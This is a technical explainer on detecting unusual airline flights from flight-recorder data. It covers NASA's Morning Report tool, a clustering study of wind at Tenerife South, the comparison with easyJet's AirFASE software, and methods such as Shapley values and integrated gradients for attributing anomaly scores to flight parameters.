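### Rising headwinds at Tenerife South

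The Tenerife study shows the benefits and limits of a cluster baseline. Nichanian and colleagues studied 1,332 A320 approaches to Runway 07 between January 2018 and July 2022. A nearby volcano can increase the headwind there by up to 40 knots.

The recorders didn't store headwind, so the researchers calculated it by subtracting groundspeed from true airspeed. They subtracted the headwind at the runway threshold from each flight's curve so that it showed changes in the wind rather than its strength. They calculated a value every 25 feet over the last 1,000 feet and removed the few approaches that ended in a go-around.

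A self-organizing map, a simple type of neural network, then grouped the curves. The map was a four-by-four grid of cells, each holding a trial curve. For each flight, the algorithm finds the cell with the closest curve and shifts that curve toward the flight's. It also shifts the curves in nearby cells, but by less. After many repetitions, similar curves are close together on the grid, and each flight belongs to the cell it matches best.

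That gave 16 groups. The researchers kept three, in which the sudden rise started at about 250, 500 and 750 feet. They dropped groups in which a rise of more than 15 knots was spread over the full 1,000 feet, and one in which a rise of about 10 knots came at scattered heights.

Some of the 88 flights in these groups may also be among the 27 that the airline had found, partly through manual work by its analysts. Nichanian and colleagues don't report the overlap, so the number of flights that only the map found could be anywhere from 61 to 88.

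The groups' near-zero separation score suggests that a typical flight was about as close to another group as to its own, although the paper calls the groups "well differentiated". The map scored better, about 0.9 out of 1, on two measures of whether similar flights stay close together. Together, the scores suggest that the wind profiles form a continuum, which the map puts in a sensible order but divides at fairly arbitrary points. This is fine for finding flights to study, but an analyst who compares a flight with its own group should look at the adjacent groups too.

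The choice of comparison flights also changes what needs explaining. Flights in the 500-foot group have unusually high airspeed and idle engines compared with all approaches to the runway. Both are normal within the group, because all of these crews met much the same wind. How well each crew held the flight path stands out instead, and the researchers suggest using the groups to find out which techniques work best. They measured airspeed relative to the approach speed computed for each landing, so a heavy aircraft did not look fast merely because it was heavy.

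### How a baseline can hide a problem

EOFDM points out that if software recognizes a flight only once the aircraft is airborne, an event rule for rejected takeoffs may never trigger, leaving those events out of any comparison. Software that relies on groundspeed alone to detect the start of taxiing can also misidentify the end of a landing when an aircraft leaves the runway on a high-speed exit, which makes the taxi-speed measurements wrong. Analysts can guard against these errors by looking at the recording on either side of the flagged phase. In the Detroit study, the algorithms analyzed three minutes of each flight, but the experts examined five.

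Narrow baselines leave too few flights for a reliable comparison. Suppose an airline divides 10,000 landings among 20 airports, two runways at each and four weight bands. The 160 groups would average about 62 landings, so roughly three flights would determine where the top 5% begins in a typical group. Many groups would be even smaller. Very small groups can also reveal who was flying, and EOFDM recommends setting a minimum number of flights for both reasons. An airline can keep its groups larger by estimating the effect of weight from all its landings, as in the 145-knot example, instead of sorting them into weight bands.

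Baselines also go out of date as airlines change procedures, routes and training. Retraining a model on all past flights every month takes a lot of time and memory, so Zhao and colleagues developed a way to update the clusters with each new batch:

1. Compare the new flights with the existing clusters and set aside any that fit none of them.
2. Search the set-aside flights, old and new, for dense groups that could be new clusters.
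3. Shift each cluster toward the new flights that belong to it.
4. Merge clusters that have become statistically indistinguishable.

The shift in step 3 is a weighted average:

new center = (1 − w) × old center + w × average of the new flights

where w is the new flights' share of all flights in the cluster so far.

The researchers tested the method on 10,674 Boeing 777 flights from 11 months. Updating with a new batch took about 1.2% of the time needed to retrain on all the data, and the resulting clusters were statistically similar to those from retraining. No major change in operations happened during those months, so the researchers simulated one by withholding almost all of one cluster and feeding it back in five batches. The method found the new cluster, which shows that it can detect a large, distinct group of flights that appears suddenly, but the test doesn't show how well it works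 when change is gradual.

Gradual change could be a problem because the formula gives old flights as much weight as new ones. Suppose a cluster of 9,000 flights averages 140 knots, and a new procedure raises the average for new flights to 144. If the new flights are close enough to stay in the cluster, its center will be only 140.4 after 1,000 of them and 142 after 9,000. Crews who follow the new procedure would look slightly fast, perhaps for years. EOFDM advises airlines to update the affected exceedance rules when procedures change, and to rerun them on flights since the change. Airlines could likewise start a new baseline on the date of the change.

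Faster updating also has a drawback. If crews gradually pick up a bad habit, it will become part of the baseline and count as normal.

A habit may also be common from the start. An airline's flight operations expert saw signs of double rotation in two of Zhao and colleagues' three takeoff clusters. In a double rotation, the nose comes up in two stages instead of one smooth movement. The expert considered this a potential problem that needed investigation, but the algorithm could not flag a takeoff for it because most takeoffs in those clusters had the same pattern. In Li's smaller set of Boeing 777 takeoffs, double rotation was rare enough to be listed as the abnormal behavior of one flagged flight.

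Matching a flight closely with similar flights can hide a problem they share. Investigators found the hard landings on Runway 09 at Bristol by comparing that runway with the other one. If they had compared a hard landing there only with earlier landings on Runway 09, it would have looked less unusual than it should. Airlines therefore need to check the baselines against their procedures and other runways, and have an expert review the clusters as well as the outliers.

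## How did NASA's early tool explain unusual flights to an airline?

NASA's Morning Report of Atypical Flights, from the early 2000s, was probably the first full system to both flag unusual flights and give analysts reasons. It ran overnight and listed the previous day's unusual flights by morning. NASA had begun the wider project in 1993, when the FAA asked for tools to make FOQA cheaper to run (Statler, 2007, *The Aviation System Monitoring and Modeling (ASMM) Project*). Battelle, a research contractor, developed the statistics, and three airlines began testing the tool in 2003.

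### From a recording to a score

NASA first chose which parameters to include in the calculation. *Example Application of The Aviation Performance Measuring System (APMS)* (Chidester, 2004) describes a version that used 39 parameters, each recorded one to eight times a second. NASA left out parameters that would produce trivial flags. For example, crews use anti-ice so rarely in summer that a single use would make a flight look extreme.

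The tool then removes bad data. *Identification of Atypical Flight Patterns* (Statler, Ferryman and colleagues, 2005), the patent on the method, describes two checks. Each value must lie within a plausible range, and it must not change implausibly from one reading to the next. These checks would catch an airspeed that jumps from 140 to 190 knots in a second, but they would miss an accelerometer stuck at 1.3 g, because that value is plausible and never changes.

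Next, the tool condenses each phase of flight into a "signature". Over short, overlapping stretches of time, it fits a curve to each parameter:

p(t) = p₀ + p₁(t − t₀) + p₂(t − t₀)² + error

The three coefficients describe the parameter's level, its slope and how fast the slope is changing, and the error term captures noise. For each of these four quantities, the tool keeps the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over the phase. With the parameter's values at the start and end of the phase, that makes 4 × 4 + 2 = 18 numbers. At 18 apiece, 39 parameters would give 702 numbers per phase. (For parameters with only a few settings, such as thrust reverser position, the patent instead uses the share of time in each setting and the number of changes.)

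The signature makes the calculation manageable but loses the order of events across parameters. In the go-around with the late gear retraction, it could show that the gear stayed down for an unusually large share of the phase, but not that the delay came after the flap selection.

Many of the 702 numbers repeat one another, since two engines usually burn fuel at nearly the same rate. The tool therefore uses principal components analysis, which replaces the original numbers with uncorrelated combinations of them. Suppose the two fuel flows have a correlation of 0.98, each measured in standard deviations from average. One component is their sum, with a variance of 1.98 after scaling, and the other is their difference, with a variance of 0.02. The tool squares a flight's value on each component and divides by that component's variance. If both engines are 2 standard deviations high, the result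 is

8 / 1.98 + 0 / 0.02 ≈ 4

whereas the simple sum of squares from the toy example would be 8 and count the same oddity twice. If one engine is 1 standard deviation high and the other 1 low, the result is

0 / 1.98 + 2 / 0.02 = 100

because engines that normally agree have disagreed.

To save effort, however, the tool can keep only the largest components, for instance enough to cover 80% or 90% of the total variance. In this example the sum alone covers 99%, so the tool would drop the difference, and the engine mismatch would no longer affect the score.

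Finally, the tool groups similar flights into clusters and combines two measures of rarity. One is p, roughly the chance that a flight would be at least this far from the average. The other is c, the share of all flights that belong to the same cluster:

score = −log p − log c

Two flights that are equally far from average, each with p = 0.001, can score differently because their clusters differ in size. With base-10 logarithms, a flight in a cluster with 40% of all flights scores 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, while one in a cluster with 1% scores 3 + 2 = 5. Giving lower scores to flights in large clusters partly addresses Li's criticism that the tool measured distance from a single center. But these flights still score higher than they should if their large, normal cluster lies far from the average.

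NASA also narrowed the comparison before computing anything. Below 18,000 feet, the tool compared a flight only with flights by the same aircraft model at the same airport. Above that altitude, it compared the flight with the latest 1,000 flights by that model.

### What reached the analyst's screen

According to Statler, the tool put the most extreme 1% of flights in level 3, the next 4% in level 2 and the next 15% in level 1. All 20% counted as atypical, but the list showed only levels 2 and 3 unless the analyst asked for level 1. This explains why Chidester gives the share of flights listed as 5%, while NASA Tech Briefs (2006) gives 20%. Statler calls the cutoffs arbitrary and says the team chose them to match the levels that airlines already used for exceedances.

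Each entry on the list had an encrypted tail number, so an analyst could notice if one aircraft, or its recorder, kept producing flags. When the analyst opened a flight, the tool showed the parameters that contributed most to the flag, five of them in Statler's example. Each parameter had two small plots of the flight's trace beside it, one against the most typical 80% of flights to show how it departed from normal, and one against all flights to show whether any others had done the same.

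The same page gave reasons in plain language. Statler, Ferryman and colleagues (2007), in *Information Display System for Atypical Flight Phase*, give an example from a final approach:

- maximum airspeed higher than normal
- average airspeed higher than normal
- pitch angle opposite to normal
- rudder angle more positive than normal
- flaps extended more than normal

They caution that someone would have to study the approach to learn which reasons, if any, were "operationally significant, contributing, causative, correlated or consequential". For example, extra flap adds drag, so it was more likely the crew's response to the high speed than its cause.

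The patent gives formulas for calculating the score but not for choosing the reasons. Each component mixes many parameters, so tracing a score back to airspeed or flaps requires an attribution method. The listed reasons may therefore describe the flight without explaining its score.

Statler follows one flagged flight through the tool's screens. The flight's altitude fell, rose and fell again, as happens in a go-around. NASA defined the phase shown as running from the first descent through 10,000 feet to the last descent through 2,500 feet above the airport, so it included both approaches. The tool plotted altitude against the percentage of the phase completed, which let it compare a long go-around with ordinary single-approach arrivals.

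The full recording showed that, just before climbing away, the aircraft was 2,488 feet above the runway at a normal 153.5 knots but descending at 1,516 feet per minute. It was also more than three "dots" above the glide slope on the cockpit instrument, where airlines typically allow half a dot. The flaps and gear were already out, so the crew had no more drag to add. A map showed the aircraft weaving to line up, then circling to land on a parallel runway. Statler considers the go-around a wise decision, which seems right. The list of parameters had led the analyst to the right flight and phase, but the recording and the map provided the evidence for that judgment.

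### Weather without the crew's identity

An analyst who sees a large deviation from the glide slope needs to know whether the crew could see the runway. In clear daylight the deviation may be trivial, or the crew may have stayed high on purpose to avoid another aircraft's wake, but in cloud it may be a serious risk. Looking up the weather normally requires the flight's date and time, which could identify the crew.

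NASA's solution was a separate program called the Aviation Data Integration System. Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues (2003), in *Aviation Data Integration System*, explain how it kept the two apart:

1. The airline's database labels each flight with a dummy key in place of its call sign and date.
2. An encrypted file holds the real date and start time.
3. The analyst picks the departure or arrival airport and a time interval relative to the flagged event.
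4. The software adds the date and time from the encrypted file and sends the request to a server.
5. The server returns the weather, and the screen leaves out the date and time.

Airlines are often reluctant to keep identifiable flight data, according to NASA's *System for Secure Integration of Aviation Data*, so this separation also removed one objection to storing the data. An analyst who remembers an unusual storm might still guess the day of the flight, so the protection is imperfect.

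Weather reports can be too coarse to explain a flag. Airports issue routine reports once or twice an hour and extra ones when conditions change enough, so a brief wind shift like the one at Detroit may never appear in a report.

NASA also tried adding radar tracks of nearby traffic, but the FAA allowed this only for demonstrations. In one demonstration, Statler's team looked at four Los Angeles arrivals that had been too high or too fast. The airline had assumed that controllers put its aircraft in that position because of other traffic. The radar tracks showed constraining traffic for only one of the four flights, a Boeing 747 five miles ahead of it. Three of the four had crossed a navigation point at 250 knots, although the chart gave 230 as the speed to expect there. Without the radar data, the airline might have complained to air traffic control.

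### What surfaced in 16,493 flights

In 2004, Chidester reported on 16,493 flights by Boeing 737s and 757s at three airlines. NASA's team examined every flight with at least one phase in the most extreme 1%. By Statler's figures that was 3.1% of the flights, or about 500. Most fell into recurring groups:

| Kind of flight | Had exceedance rules caught it? |
|---|---|
| Arrival with too much height or speed | Usually only if it became an unstable approach |
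| Turbulence, with crews slowing down for it | Occasionally |
| Go-around | Mostly, but the rules also mislabeled many other flights as go-arounds |
| Unusual reverse thrust, elevator or rudder after landing | Very rarely |
| Steep or fast climb by a light aircraft | No |
| Takeoff at unusually high speed | No, the speeds were below the airlines' limits |
| Evasive maneuver after a collision-avoidance warning | No |
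| Unusual path to the runway | Only if it caused a low-altitude deviation or a high descent rate |

The tool also flagged routine takeoffs at reduced power. Several of the other groups are harmless or even correct flying, such as a light aircraft climbing quickly or a crew following a collision-avoidance warning. An analyst with only the score would have to open each recording to learn this, but with the listed parameters could probably dismiss many such flights in a minute.

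At the first two airlines, reviewers found about half of the flags interesting. Many of the rest came from bad data or from engine parameters that were each only slightly unusual but so numerous that they outweighed everything else. NASA improved the filters and removed the parameters that kept causing trivial flags. At the third airline, reviewers found 74% of the flags interesting. The changes probably helped, but the reviewers and flights were also different.

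NASA counted a flag as interesting if experts thought it could matter and deserved further study. This test is looser than safety relevance, the criterion Oehling and Barry used for their 16% figure.

The high-energy arrivals were the most useful discovery. These aircraft had 10–30% more energy to lose before landing than a standard three-degree path requires. Unstable approaches almost always began this way, so airlines could look for the problem several miles earlier than they could with their exceedance rules.

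However, the flights the tool flagged made crews seem much better at handling high-energy arrivals than they were. NASA followed up by searching one airline's data for every arrival that fit a definition of high energy, and found three to four times as many as the Morning Report had. Crews brought about half of the Morning Report's flagged arrivals under control in time. In the full set, they did so in only a quarter of cases, and more than 70% continued through an unstable approach to a landing. According to Statler, the tool found flights that were "doubly rare", with both a high-energy arrival and an uncommon recovery. Landing from an unstable approach was more dangerous, but too common for the tool to flag. Statler warns against generalizing from these rates, because neither the airlines nor the flights were a random sample.

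### The comparison with easyJet's exceedance software

*Comparative Analyses of Operational Flights with AirFASE and The Morning Report Tools* (Maille and Statler, 2009) tested the tool against AirFASE, exceedance software developed by Airbus and Teledyne. More than 100 airlines used AirFASE at the time, including easyJet. The test used all 289 easyJet flights by Airbus A319s between one pair of cities over about six months. The first 210 served as the baseline, and both tools analyzed the other 79.

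AirFASE found 258 events in the 79 flights, 19 of them high-severity. The Morning Report found 5 phases at level 3, each on a different flight. Only one high-severity event matched a level 3 phase. On that flight, FL_02, AirFASE detected excessive speed at 1,000 feet on approach. The Morning Report's plots showed the airspeed above the baseline band and the altitude falling faster than usual.

The Morning Report gave lower levels to two other high-severity events. One was a short flare, in which the crew raised the nose less than usual before touchdown. The other was a fast climb on FL_06. AirFASE reported that the aircraft was too fast, and the Morning Report's plots also suggested why. The parameter list contained altitude, acceleration, speed and fuel flow, and the fuel flow showed that the crew had used full power when most flights used less.

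The tool missed the other 16:

| High-severity event | Missed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing too fast | 7 of 7 | The researchers had switched off analysis of ground phases |
| Too fast at 1,000 feet on approach | 7 of 8 | The inputs included airspeed, but not its difference from the target speed for the aircraft's weight |
| Collision-avoidance warning | 1 of 1 | The inputs left out the warning |
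| High descent rate on approach | 1 of 1 | High descent rates were common in the baseline |

Fifteen of the 16 misses therefore came mainly from how the researchers set up the tool. The missed fast approaches are another example of the 145-knot problem, and Maille and Statler suggest adding the difference between airspeed and target speed as a parameter.

Changing the inputs, however, would not reliably fix the missed descent rate. By AirFASE's rules, 172 of the 289 flights had at least a low-severity version of the same event, so this one looked normal. Maille and Statler therefore advise looking for a systemic problem when an exceedance is serious but the Morning Report finds nothing unusual about the flight.

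### Four flights with a list of parameters

The other four level 3 phases show how much an analyst can learn from a list of parameters. AirFASE had found no event in three of them and a low-severity event in the fourth.

**FL_19, fuel flow.** The list for the early climb consisted of fuel flow in both engines and forward acceleration. All three showed the same strange pattern for about 30 seconds. Maille and Statler rejected a recording error as the cause because a faulty recorder should distort every parameter and a faulty sensor only one, while this pattern appeared in fuel flow, engine speed and acceleration, which are physically linked. They concluded that the fuel controller might be at fault and recommended searching more flights for the pattern.

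Maille and Statler's argument makes a recording error unlikely, but it doesn't establish a controller fault. If the crew or the autothrust changed the commanded thrust, that would also affect both engines and then the acceleration. They don't discuss this. Throttle position was not one of the tool's inputs, so it could not have appeared on the list.

**FL_20, braking.** On landing, the airspeed began to fall late, and the deceleration was then unusually strong. This suggested late, hard braking, which AirFASE had recorded as a low-severity "questionable braking" event. The clusters supported this interpretation, because FL_20 was in a group of only five flights that included all three AirFASE had flagged for questionable braking at any severity. This was the most secure of the four interpretations because a second system had detected the same thing. The traces don't show whether the crew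 had a good reason to brake late, as crews do at Zurich.

FL_21 was an unclear case. The list for its descent contained low engine speed, an unusual rudder position and a high rate of descent. Maille and Statler thought the rudder position was probably due to a crosswind. They suggested that the aircraft had become slow after the engines had been at idle for a couple of minutes, and that the pilot had added power and lowered the nose to avoid a stall. They called this speculation because they had no display of the airspeed.

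However, airspeed was one of the tool's inputs, and the signature includes each parameter's minimum. A speed near the stall should have stood out, but airspeed was not among the main contributors, which is some evidence against their theory. An analyst could settle the question by opening the airspeed trace. But an analyst who looks only at the listed parameters may use them to explain the flight and never check airspeed, which would test that explanation.

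Flight FL_22 stood out for a sudden step in fuel flow during takeoff. The baseline plot showed two bands, one for normal power and a fainter one for the few flights that used full power. FL_22 began in the normal band and moved to the full-power band after 15 seconds. The researchers then looked at the throttle, which was not among the main contributors. The crew had advanced it slightly when acceleration faded. Acceleration recovered, then faded again, and the crew selected full power. Maille and Statler suggested that the cause was a change in the wind, possibly wind shear, and judged that the crew had reacted appropriately.

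Here they could identify the crew's decision directly from the parameter and the plot, but they could only guess at the reason for it. The tool used the aircraft's wind-shear warning only for landings, and Maille and Statler don't report checking the weather. They could also have tried to estimate the headwind from the recording, as Nichanian and colleagues later did at Tenerife.

Maille and Statler call the list of contributing parameters an "extremely valuable aid" to understanding a flight. Their study didn't measure this, though FL_22 makes it plausible. Statler was also one of the tool's inventors, and the report doesn't say whether easyJet followed up on the four flights or what it found. Most importantly, nobody reviewed the same flags without the explanations. An experienced pilot with the raw traces of FL_22 might have noticed the power change just as quickly. A fair test would have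 given some analysts the lists and plots and others only the flight and phase, then compared their conclusions and how long they took.

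## How is an anomaly score divided among flight parameters?

The Morning Report could list the parameters behind a flag, but its patent gave no formula for ranking them. A one-line formula can divide the simplest anomaly scores among parameters. When a score accounts for correlations between parameters, several ways of dividing it are defensible, and they can rank different parameters first for the same flight.

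### Adding up standard deviations

The score in the speed and descent-rate example has this general form before taking the square root, where μ is a parameter's average and σ its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

score = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²

Each parameter contributes its own square. Since squaring removes the sign, the software should also show z itself.

This division is only as good as the score, which treats parameters as unrelated. It can't detect that two parameters have stopped moving together.

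### Two engines that disagree

Suppose the fuel flows of an aircraft's two engines have a correlation of 0.9. On one flight, engine 1's fuel flow is 2 standard deviations above its mean and engine 2's is at its mean. The squared deviations sum to 4, which is unremarkable.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

D² = Σⱼ Σₖ ωⱼₖ (xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ)

where the weights ωⱼₖ come from the inverse of the covariance matrix. For these two engines, with fuel flow in standard deviations, it becomes

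D² = (z₁² + z₂² − 1.8 z₁z₂) / 0.19

The flight's squared distance is 4 / 0.19 = 21.05. If both engines were 2 standard deviations high, it would be only 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.21, because it is fairly normal for both engines to run high together.

The term z₁z₂ belongs to both engines, so someone has to decide how to share it. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, in effect split each shared term equally:

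contribution of k = (xₖ − μₖ) Σⱼ ωⱼₖ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

This gives engine 1 all 21.05 and engine 2 nothing, since engine 2 is exactly average. The arithmetic is right, but a maintenance engineer who read it might examine only engine 1. The anomaly is the mismatch between the engines, and engine 2 could equally be at fault, for example if the crew had set high power and engine 2 failed to respond.

A contribution can also be negative. If engine 2 were 1 standard deviation high, the total would be 7.37, made up of 11.58 for engine 1 and −4.21 for engine 2. Engine 2's contribution is negative because its high reading partly matches engine 1's, which makes the flight look more normal. A bar chart that showed only the size of each contribution would make engine 2 appear to raise the score.

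An explanation of a mismatch is clearer when it describes the relationship between the engines. Dividing the distance into a part for the engines' sum and a part for their difference, as the Morning Report did, assigns 20.0 of the 21.05 to the difference. An engineer can also act on "Engine 1 is burning far more fuel than engine 2." An airline can get this explanation by giving the detector the difference as a separate parameter.

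### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a flight, it reveals the parameters one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of parameters that doesn't include i, n is the number of parameters, and v(S) is the score when only the parameters in S are known. The contributions add up to the total, a parameter that never changes the score gets zero, and two parameters with identical effects get equal shares.

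With 60 parameters there are more than a billion billion possible sets, so software usually tries only a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, scores the flight with different sets of parameters present and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser proved that their formula equals the Shapley value when each absent parameter is set to its average, so it needs no sampling.

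The harder problem is defining "absent". A detector built for 60 parameters can't score a flight with 59, so something has to fill the gap. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, describe three options:

- Use a fixed reference input, such as the average.
- Average the score over the values that the absent parameter would normally take, given the known ones.
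- Use whatever nearby values give the lowest score.

The third option is their own proposal. In the engine example, if only engine 1's fuel flow is known and engine 2's can take any value, the lowest possible score is 4, with engine 2 at 1.8. If only engine 2's is known, the lowest score is 0. Engine 1 therefore adds 4 when revealed first and 21.05 when revealed second, an average of 12.53. Engine 2 adds 0 when revealed first and 17.05 when revealed second, an average of 8.53.

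A detector that scored only the observed parameters would give the same answer. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser remark that replacing absent parameters by their means is equivalent to scoring only the observed ones, but this is true only if the absent parameters are uncorrelated with the observed ones. Here, engine 1 alone scores 21.05 when the absent parameters are replaced by their means and 4 when they are left out.

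The table shows how the division changes with the choice of stand-in.

| What stands in for an absent fuel flow | Engine 1 | Engine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The average | 21.05 | 0 |
| Nothing (score only the observed engine) | 12.53 | 8.53 |
| An average over normal values, given the other engine | 11.53 | 7.53 |
| A normal flight with both engines 1 SD high | 11.05 | 8.95 |
| A normal flight with both engines 2 SD high | 0 | 16.84 |

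The last three rows each add up to less than 21.05 because they divide only the excess over a normal flight's score. All five rows are valid attributions. The first row means that engine 1 is high for an ordinary flight, and the last means that engine 2 is low for a flight at high power.

Software can also report the shared part of the score separately. Engine 1 alone scores 4, engine 2 alone scores 0, and the remaining 17.05 appears only when both are known. This remainder comes from the mismatch between the engines, and the second row of the table splits it equally between them.

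### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is another method that compares a flagged flight with a reference input. It works for detectors whose score changes smoothly, such as neural networks:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

In practice, the software takes these steps:

1. Choose a normal reference input r.
2. Move from r to the flagged flight x in small, equal steps, changing all parameters together.
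3. At each step, measure how sensitive the score F is to each parameter.
4. Average each parameter's sensitivity and multiply it by the distance the parameter moved.

The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores. For the Mahalanobis distance, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same contributions when they use the same reference input, so the three table rows with a fixed reference apply to both methods. For neural networks, the two methods can give different contributions.

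*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) recommends using the nearest normal example as the reference. The method first clusters the normal data so that rare but normal ways of operating are also represented. In the engine example, the nearest balanced flight has both engines 1 standard deviation high, so the score is divided fairly evenly between them.

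### Choosing the reference input

Changing the reference input can completely change which parameters look responsible for an anomaly. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give an example with five parameters, each pair correlated at 0.9, which read 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5 standard deviations above average. Measured from the average, the contributions are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84, so the last three parameters look responsible. They then replace the average with the values expected for the parameters if the first two readings were wrong and the other three right. The contributions become 34.89, 7.07, −0.86, 1.28 and 4.88, so the first parameter dominates.

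The average is convenient, but it may describe a flight that couldn't exist. If some crews land with flaps at 25 and others at 30, the average is a setting between the two that no crew can select. Filling gaps with randomly chosen normal values causes a similar problem, because a random airspeed may not suit the aircraft's weight.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, instead take replacements from normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly. They replace one sensor at a time and measure how far the score falls:

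contribution of j = average of [ f(original) − f(original with sensor j replaced) ]

In the engine example with bell-curve data, random replacements give engine 1 a contribution of 15.79 and engine 2 a contribution of −5.26. Engine 2's contribution is negative because a random fuel flow for it usually matches engine 1 even worse than the real one did. Matched replacements give 20.05 and 16.05. These add up to more than the total score, so they aren't shares of it, but they correctly show that changing either engine's fuel flow would nearly remove the anomaly.

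Mishra and colleagues also prove that the results of the two kinds of replacement differ by at most the score's maximum sensitivity to the sensor, multiplied by the distance between the sensor's overall distribution and its distribution in matching conditions. This limit is zero for a parameter unrelated to the others, so the choice of replacement matters only for related parameters such as fuel flow, airspeed and pitch.

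They report that their method identified root causes more accurately on data from a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and on a second benchmark. However, it needs similar normal periods, which may not exist if several things went wrong on one flight. Takeishi and Kawahara raised a related objection in 2020, that estimating what is normal given an abnormal reading is unrealistic because the reading lies outside the data.

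The reference input should come from the baseline the analyst has in mind. If the analyst is asking why an approach was unusual for its runway and weight, using a fleet-wide average will instead explain why the approach differed from the fleet as a whole.

### How reconstruction spreads the error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a flight into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on normal flights, it should rebuild normal flights well and unusual ones badly. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

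e = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value. Principal components analysis can produce the same kind of score.

Each parameter has its own term in the sum, but displaying those terms as the explanation can mislead. A faulty parameter distorts the compressed numbers, which in turn distort the rebuilt values of healthy parameters.

Suppose a simple model keeps only the average of the two engines' fuel flows and rebuilds both readings from it. If the readings are 2 and 0, it rebuilds both as 1. Each reading then has an error of 1, even if only engine 1's sensor is faulty.

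A healthy parameter can get a larger error than a faulty one. Suppose a model compresses parameters a and b into the single number s = 0.8a + 0.6b, then rebuilds them as 0.8s and 0.6s. If a faulty sensor reads a = 5 while b is correctly 0, then s is 4 and the rebuilt values are 3.2 and 2.4. The squared error is 3.24 for the faulty parameter and 5.76 for the healthy one.

*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) measured how often this kind of confusion occurs. The data described cars by 11 features, such as weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi changed one feature of one car to the highest value in the test set.

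| Ranking method | Altered feature ranked first | Altered feature in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 31.6% | 60.5% |
| Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% |

Random guessing would rank the right feature first about 9% of the time. Shapley values did considerably better but still put the wrong feature first in more than half of the trials. Some of the changes may have been too small to find, since raising a car's weight to the highest value would barely change a car that was already heavy.

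Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, used SHAP to explain why the network rebuilt a parameter wrongly. Their method has four steps:

1. List the parameters with the largest errors, for instance those that make up 80% of the total.
2. For each one, use Kernel SHAP to attribute its rebuilt value to the other parameters.
3. Label a parameter "contributing" if it pushed the rebuilt value away from the recorded one, and "offsetting" if it pushed the value closer.
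4. Show both groups beside the parameter with the error.

A flight's recorded airspeed might be 150 knots and the rebuilt value 138. If the aircraft's low weight reduced the rebuilt value, the explanation would list weight as a contributor. The analyst could then conclude that the aircraft was fast for its weight, which the airspeed error alone wouldn't show.

To test the method, Antwarg and colleagues generated data in which one feature was always the sum of two others, then broke the rule in 5,000 records. The explanations identified the right three features in all but seven of those records, and in every one after the researchers enlarged the background set, the sample of records that supplies SHAP's reference values. But the correct answer was all three features, so the test doesn't show that the method can identify which one was altered. For the two engines, it would correctly identify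 both, and the engineer would still have to find the fault.

### Forecast residuals

A detector can also forecast what a normal flight would do next and measure the error, or residual. MITRE, an American research organization, tried this in *On the Exploration of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Anomaly Detection* (2024). A Temporal Fusion Transformer is a forecasting neural network that accepts changing inputs, such as wind, and fixed ones, such as the runway.

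The researchers trained it on normal arrivals by one type of wide-body aircraft at one American airport. It took in 64 readings, five seconds apart, and forecast the next eight. The error for speed was

RMSE = √[ Σ (forecast speed − actual speed)² / 8 ]

and they calculated the error for altitude in the same way. An analyst can therefore see directly whether speed, altitude or both departed from the forecast.

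They then tested whether the errors could separate unstable approaches from normal ones at 130 seconds before touchdown:

| Rule for flagging | Unstable approaches flagged | Normal approaches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speed error above 5.15 | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Altitude error above 64 | 33.3% | 7.0% |
| Either error above those limits | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Either error above looser limits (5.85 and 85) | 45.5% | 7.0% |

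Using both parameters improved detection even at the same false-alarm rate. The real detection rates are probably lower, because the researchers chose the moment and the limits using the same flights they tested on. They also used thresholds to label approaches as unstable, so some of those approaches may not have been unusual.

Raw residuals for different flight parameters aren't directly comparable. On normal arrivals, the average error was about 3 for speed and 83 for altitude, so a speed error of 9 is more unusual than an altitude error of 125. The software should therefore divide each error by its normal size before ranking the parameters.

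A residual identifies the forecast that failed, but not the input responsible. The network does assign importance weights to its inputs, but the researchers calculated these across normal flights, so they describe the model in general and can't explain a particular flag. The paper leaves automatic identification of what led to an anomaly for future work. A slow drift may also escape, because a forecast that starts from an aircraft already flying fast may predict that it will stay fast. (Timing raises problems of its own, which the next section covers.)

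### Detectors that need a second method

Some detectors have no separate terms to display:

| Detector | Where the contributions come from |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared standard deviations | The squares themselves |
| Mahalanobis distance | A formula, once someone chooses how to share the joint terms |
| Principal components or autoencoder | Each parameter's reconstruction error, which can spread |
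| Forecasting model | Each forecast parameter's residual |
| One-class support vector machine | A second method |
| Isolation forest | A second method |
| Local Outlier Factor or Probability | A second method |

A one-class support vector machine is a kernel method, which scores a flight by its similarity to stored examples. One common measure of similarity is

exp(−(d₁² + d₂² + …)) = exp(−d₁²) × exp(−d₂²) × …

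where each d is the scaled difference on one parameter. The effects multiply, so each depends on the others. Suppose airspeed and descent rate both differ by d = 2. Whichever is revealed first cuts the similarity from 1 to 0.018, and the second can only cut it from 0.018 to 0.0003. Averaging over both orders gives each parameter half, which is sensible, but nobody could read that directly from the score.

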